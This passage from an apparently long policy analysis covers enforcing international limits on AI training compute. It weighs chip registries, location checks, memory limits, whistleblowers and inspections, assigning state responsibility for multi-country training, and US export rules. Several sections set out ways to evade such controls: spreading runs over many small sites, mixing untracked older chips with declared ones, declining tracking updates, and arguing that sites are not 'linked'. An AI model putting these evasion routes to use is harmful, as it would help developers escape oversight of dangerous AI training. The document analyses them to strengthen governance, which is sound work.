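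The amendment has no effect at 10^24 FLOP, the level of the treaty's own ban, because Rahman's cheapest way to reach it uses two sites with 16 H100s each, and each site has exactly the permitted amount of memory. The cheapest way to reach 10^26 FLOP also uses sites of this kind. The new limit therefore mainly affects efforts between those levels, where chips with more memory had been the better choice.

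Rahman expects little burden on anyone else. Workstations with four to eight chips, single servers with eight H100s and rendering farms, which use a different kind of memory, would stay below the limit. But Rahman writes that only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes would have to register, which doesn't match the proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Under the proposed limit, a university with three eight-chip A100 servers in one room would have to register because they have 1,920 gigabytes in total, although their combined speed is less than half the speed limit. The burden still seems modest, but it would fall on some ordinary research groups.

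### Finding chips that nobody declared

A register's value depends on how well unregistered clusters can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this search is the first part of verification to fail as facilities get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

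Sales records can help find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary small owners, but Rahman's network for 10^25 FLOP needs only 544 chips, about one in 1,800 of that million. Scher and colleagues say smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

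Rahman argues that a registry is especially effective against dispersed training because splitting wastes compute and so requires more chips. That is true of an effort that needs tens of thousands of chips, but the registry would have to be almost complete to catch one that needs a few hundred.

### Location checks

A chip registry records who owns each chip and when it is sold, moved or scrapped. Location checks would test those entries. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only this chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

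d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between challenge and reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Several servers can narrow the area down. This is good enough to expose a chip that has left the country, but it would not normally single out a building. To find small sites within a country, inspectors would still need addresses from the registry, or a lead from the chips that had stopped answering.

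Rahman also considers chips that stop working unless the authorities renew a license. A related mechanism would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman writes that this would block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but DiLoCo was designed to work without fast connections between sites. Limiting fast connections would keep each site small but might not stop the sites from training together.

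The chips already in use do not have these features, and most cannot gain them later. Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking to software updates for existing chips, but an owner who wants to avoid tracking can decline the update. This gap will last as long as the old chips remain useful. Recent training methods also work with mixed hardware, so a developer could declare a run on new, tracked chips that stays below a limit, then exceed the limit by adding old, unregistered chips.

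### More sites and more people

Every additional site needs a building, electricity, an internet connection, deliveries and someone to repair the machines, all of which create records and witnesses. If every site independently had a 1 percent chance of exposure during the run, the chance of at least one exposure would be 2 percent for the two sites that reach 10^24 FLOP, 29 percent for the 34 sites in Rahman's estimate for 10^25, and 82 percent for five times as many sites as that. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real sites are not independent, because one technician or supplier may know about many of them. But the calculation illustrates why the memory limit may have more effect by increasing the number of sites than by raising the price.

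One weakness in the argument is the number of sites it assumes. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to keep all the technicians quiet. The networks in Rahman's later paper range from two sites to about 4,700. An order for 32 H100s is an ordinary purchase, and a handful of people could install them.

The draft treaty forbids retaliation against people who report violations, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting, and offers asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues leave out payments, which governments might regard as bribing their citizens to defect. Rahman favors rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting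 illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend them to reports of unauthorized training.

A tip could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Under the treaty, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first agree by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, which is too few to search hundreds of suspicious buildings, though a single site may hold evidence that leads to the others. Rahman advises inspecting a network's suspected sites at the same time, because a training run that uses modern methods can continue after losing some sites.

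### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments introduced them and how much they would burden people who are not evading anything.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
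| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one author's judgments, not based on any test or scoring method. The top rating for registries depends on location features that today's chips lack. The high rating for bandwidth caps is for a policy that Rahman considers impossible to enforce, since fast internet costs almost nothing compared with the chips at each site.

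Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, disagree with Rahman about whistleblowers. They rate whistleblowers "very useful" for checking on other countries, at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for finding clusters at home. Rahman rates them more useful at home than abroad, because a program in one country cannot easily reach or protect people inside another government's secret project. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that foreign inspectors have few other sources there, and that even a secret project employs many people. Both points can be true, since whistleblowers may be the best source on a state's hidden sites and still be unreliable.

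Every measure that Rahman recommends is less effective against states than against non-state actors, except the memory limit and inspections, which are rated medium against both. A government that wants to cheat compiles its own register, controls its own police and can put chips in military buildings closed to foreigners.

### The surveillance objection

A common objection is that controlling dispersed computing would take more surveillance than any free society should accept, and part of this is hard to dispute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and acknowledge that the size of cluster that must be monitored would have to fall at the same rate. If it started at 16 H100s, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually matter too. Scher and colleagues doubt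 that anyone could monitor those, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

The proposal would slow the decline by restricting research, including research on dispersed training, so that the limit can stay at 16 H100s. This protects home computers but shifts some of the surveillance from machines to researchers, whom governments would interview and whose employment they would track.

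Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and monitors training. They propose narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards, and note that owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because the first people to control a superhuman AI, perhaps one to ten of them, might hold unprecedented power. This argument will persuade readers who expect such an AI soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the monitoring.

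The surveillance needed also depends on the compute limit. Two other treaty proposals in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. One would start licensing clusters at a speed equal to about 100 H100s, and the other at about 1,000. Few clusters of that size belong to individuals or small research groups. The objection is strongest against a ban at 10^24 FLOP and much weaker against a reporting duty at 10^25 or 10^26.

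### How long governments have

Two papers from 2026 warn that it may become too late to build such controls. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers everything that could make restraint impossible, including the spread of chips, better methods for dispersed training and more efficient algorithms. Much of this is hard to reverse, and nobody knows in advance how much of it would rule out restraint. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, therefore wants governments to act before deciding whether to restrict AI at all, by requiring always-on location tracking in new chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and steering small buyers toward renting chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. More renting would avoid much of the later search for small clusters, but universities and small firms would depend more on a few large companies.

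*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the engineering readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. It cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to spread. If work began now, the chips would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034, and by then chip production may no longer be concentrated enough to control. This makes Barnett's call for an early start more urgent, but a treaty signed in the next few years would still have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants.

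The papers also set different standards for the hardware. Barnett wants monitoring mechanisms that can withstand attacks by states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* requires only that tampering leave evidence, as with the seals that international inspectors place on nuclear material. The lower standard is easier to meet and works well in a declared facility, where inspectors can examine the chips. At a hidden site, where no inspector would see the evidence, Barnett's requirement that a chip prove its location in order to function would be far more useful, provided the owner could not disable the check.

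## Deciding which states answer for a multi-country effort

A government can fine the developer directly under national law, but a treaty binds governments, so it also needs a rule for which government is responsible for a training effort. Suppose the developer in the running example is based in state A. It trains on chips in A, B and C, a cloud company from D owns the chips, and the finished weights are stored on servers in E. All five governments have some connection with the effort, and each can argue that the others are responsible.

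### Four bases of attribution

A treaty could tie the effort to a state in four ways. Only one of them, assigning the computing to the state where it takes place, divides the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP among several states.

| Basis | State that answers | FLOP attributed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of computing | A, B and C, where the chips ran | Each state's part | The developer can add more states |
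| Control over the developer | A, where the company directing the training has its headquarters or ultimate parent | 2.4 × 10^25 | The company can move, or several companies can share control |
| Ownership of the hardware | D, home of the cloud company | 2.4 × 10^25 | The owner may not know what its customers compute |
| Possession of the model | E, where the weights are | 2.4 × 10^25 | Weights are easy to copy, and the training is already over |

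Responsibility based on where the computing takes place is the easiest to enforce, because the host government can send inspectors into the building or cut off the electricity. Basing it on control over the developer ties responsibility to the decision to train, however many countries the chips are in, but the state with jurisdiction over the developer has no right to inspect a data center in another country. Basing it on ownership of the hardware identifies a company that has billing records, but would make the home states of a few large cloud companies responsible for much of the world's training.

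Possession of the model matters when a state has other countries do all the computing and then takes delivery of the model. But possession alone is a poor basis for deciding which states are responsible, because if the developer published the weights, almost every state would soon possess them.

### Shares or the whole effort

Suppose a treaty limits each state to 10^25 FLOP for any one model and counts computing where it takes place. For a training effort spread across several countries, it could hold each state responsible for its own share, or hold every state that knowingly took part responsible for the whole effort.

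| Split among A, B and C | Rule | A | B | C | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | Own share | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | A only |
| Equal thirds | Own share | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | None |
| Either | Whole effort | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | All three |

If each state answers only for its share of the computing, no operation counts twice, and a state that hosted 1 percent of the work is not blamed for the rest. But the combined limit rises with the number of participants. Three states can reach almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP together, and ten can reach almost 10^26. Each can also keep a copy of the finished model, so a state that contributes a third of the computing may get the benefit of all of it.

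Under the whole-effort rule, a developer gains nothing by spreading the effort across more states. The rule should apply only to limits on a model, because applying it to a worldwide total would mean counting the example three times. The rule may also seem harsh on a state with a very small part. A treaty could soften this by using the whole effort to decide whether a state has broken the limit, and the state's share to decide how severe the consequences are.

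Defining "knowingly" is harder. If only actual knowledge counts, a host government is better off not asking what its data centers are running. A treaty could instead require governments to collect a declaration for every large job, stating who directs it, which checkpoint it started from and where else the model is being trained. A government that never asked would be treated as if it knew, but one that collected and checked the declarations would have an excuse if the developer lied.

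Unexplained computing has to be added up across states, along with the declared jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center could account for its chips' activities and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If 20 states each accounted for all but 5 × 10^23 FLOP, each would look safe on its own, but the unexplained computing would total 10^25 FLOP.

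### What general international law supplies

Where a treaty has no rule of its own, the general law of state responsibility applies. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set it out in 59 articles, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces. International courts treat many of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time.

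| Articles | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | A state answers for its own organs, even if they exceed their instructions | A national laboratory trains past the limit its ministry set |
| 8 | A state answers for private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry directs a company to train the model |
| 11 | A state answers for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a private run and declares it a national project |
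| 15 | A series of acts can be a breach if the obligation defines them as wrongful in aggregate | One government performs all three stages |
| 16 | A state answers for knowingly helping another state's breach, if the act would also be wrongful for the helper | B's government lends A's government a cluster |
| 47 | If several states are responsible for the same act, each can be held responsible for it | A and B run the effort jointly |

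Article 15 fits staged training by a single state well. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the breach occurs a quarter of the way through the second stage and then extends back to the start of the first. But the article does not add state A's computing to state B's, because it covers only a series of acts by one state.

Articles 16 and 47 do not fill this gap. If a treaty counts only each state's own share, no state is in breach under an equal split, so there is no breach to assist in or be jointly responsible for. With the 50/30/20 split, A has broken the limit, and B and C may be responsible for helping if their governments knowingly supplied the machines. Even then, under the Commission's official commentary, a helper is responsible only to the extent that it contributed. A rule that makes every knowing participant responsible for the whole effort is therefore stricter than general law, and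 negotiators would have to write it into the treaty. They can do so because special rules take precedence over the general articles.

The last condition in Article 16 also exempts states outside the treaty. If B has not joined, the training would not be wrongful for B, so B can help A without being responsible under this article.

### Private runs and the duty to prevent them

All of this assumes that governments do the training. A private company's run is not automatically the act of the state where the company is based, even if the state licensed the data center, subsidized it or owns shares in the company. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute abuses by the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, to the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped them. The court found that the United States had not been shown to have effective control over the operations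 in which the abuses occurred. Giving an AI company a tax break would be a much weaker basis for holding a state responsible.

Human rights law has a similar gap. It imposes duties on states, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not currently require private developers to guard against existential threats from AI. That leaves treaties as the main way to hold governments responsible for private training.

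A treaty can make a state's failure to prevent a training run a breach in its own right. The state then answers for its own inaction, and nobody has to prove that it controlled the company. The International Court of Justice applied this distinction in 2007, when it found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it. The court also held that such a duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, but does not require it to succeed. On that reading, a government that kept a proper register and inspected suspicious sites might not be in breach if it missed one small hidden cluster.

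Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty of prevention when the event it had to prevent occurs, so the treaty has to define that event carefully. If the event is "more than 10^25 FLOP of training on the state's territory", a run of between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP split equally among three states doesn't count as the event in any of them. If it is "the training of a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, partly on the state's territory", all three states have to prevent the run.

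Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages, in countries A, B and C in turn, and the total computing passes the limit during the second stage. A's data center has already finished by then, so A can no longer stop the computing, but it could have stopped the developer from sending the checkpoint abroad. Each state's duty should therefore cover transfers of checkpoints as well as computing.

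No treaty in force imposes a duty of this kind. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, and it creates no obligation aimed at general-purpose models. The convention also lets its parties choose how to deal with the private sector, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

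### Jurisdiction in the draft treaties

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct a training run above the limits. A party that discovers such a run must report and halt it. But the draft does not define "jurisdiction". This duty to prevent clearly covers a company training at home. It is less clear that it covers the same company training on rented chips abroad, because states can regulate their companies' foreign activities but often choose not to.

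It is also unclear whether the host state, B, is responsible. A cloud company in B that rents out chips may not count as "conducting" its customer's training run, so B could argue that nobody in its jurisdiction broke the limit.

The draft covers research more thoroughly than training runs. It forbids parties to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. This long list is meant to make each state responsible for its part. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article on training runs has no such list, and adding the same one there would settle most of the doubt about B.

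The approval procedure may matter more than these definitions. The inspectors who approve runs above 10^22 FLOP would represent the United States and China, and all reports go to one technical body, which passes them on to both governments. The same few people would therefore see the declared parts in A, B and C. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It book website, the technical body keeps reports of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and a run counts as approved if the body does not respond within 30 days. Keeping the reports confidential protects commercial secrets better, but it means only one office could notice that three reports describe one model.

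*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also cover the state where the weights end up. Each party would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP, so State E would have to act even if all the training took place elsewhere. This prohibition would be difficult to apply to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, so their draft restricts only further training.

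A treaty binds only its parties, so neither draft can impose duties on a state that has not joined. Scher and colleagues try to keep computing power out of such states. Under their draft, the presumption is that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, and a party that wants to withdraw must first give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. Developers in non-party states could still rent chips in party states, where inspectors would monitor them, and a ban on such rentals appears in the commentary only as a possible further step. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore overstate the draft's reach when they list it as the only one of eight proposals that restricts non-parties' access to cloud computing.

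Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### How the United States reaches foreign computing

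States can regulate computing abroad without a treaty. Chinese companies have been able to use restricted American chips remotely, in data centers outside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

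Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since November 19. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

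Under this approach, who controls the customer matters far more than where the computing happens. The United States has leverage because the chips fall under its export controls, whoever owns them now. The approach is older than the new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the chips go to a third country. A headquarters test like this makes opening a foreign subsidiary much less useful for avoiding the controls.

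The rule also counts computing at several sites together. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. One H100 has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Each of the three sites in the running example would be well above that limit, with some 2,300 chips. Smaller sites are added together if they are "linked", which means networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

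It is unclear whether low-communication training would make sites "linked". Three sites with 750 chips each could train the model in about ten months while exchanging only occasional updates. If unrelated cloud companies owned the sites, they could plausibly deny running a unified whole. Training in stages at one site after another probably would not link the sites. The rule limits computing speed, not total computing, and was not designed to measure how much computing went into any one model. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up sites to be a key issue.

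The United States has also tried to control the finished model. The January 2025 rule that would have capped chip imports would also have required companies to get a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) adds that a cloud company could be liable for aiding a customer's unlicensed export and should ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

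One powerful state can therefore combine several bases of attribution without anyone's agreement, as long as other countries depend on its chips. That leverage does not extend to chips made without American technology. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, so it would not affect an American developer that divided its training among the same foreign data centers.

### National totals in arms control

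Arms-control treaties have long limited national totals, and some counted several governments together. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of large warships each. The British total included the dominions' navies, and Australia sank its only battlecruiser in 1924 to help meet it. The treaty also restricted the warships that a party's shipyards could build for countries outside the treaty, so a state had obligations concerning ships built on its territory even if another country would own them.

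The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, leaving warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In a 1992 protocol, the four states took over the Soviet obligations and agreed to arrange among themselves how to stay within the single Soviet limit. This shared limit is a useful model for states that train AI together, because the group's total stays the same however its members divide it.

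The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private activity. Each party may have at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for permitted purposes like medical research. Each party is responsible for activity in places under its jurisdiction, and must also forbid its citizens to break the convention anywhere in the world.

None of these treaties had to deal with something that several states could build together and then each keep in full. A warhead in Ukraine did not give Belarus a second one. For AI training, a national total therefore needs a further rule that counts the joint effort as a whole:

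> Each party must prevent a training effort above the limit if any of the computing takes place on its territory or if a person or company based there directs it. All the computing in the effort counts toward the limit, wherever it takes place. Each party must also prevent the transfer of checkpoints from its territory to such an effort.

Under this rule, A, B and C would all have to act in the example, however the developer divided the work among them. D would not, although the treaty could require it to make its cloud companies report what they know about foreign customers. E would not have to act either if it only received the finished weights. A ban on accepting models from prohibited efforts would cover E, but would be almost impossible to enforce once someone had published the weights.
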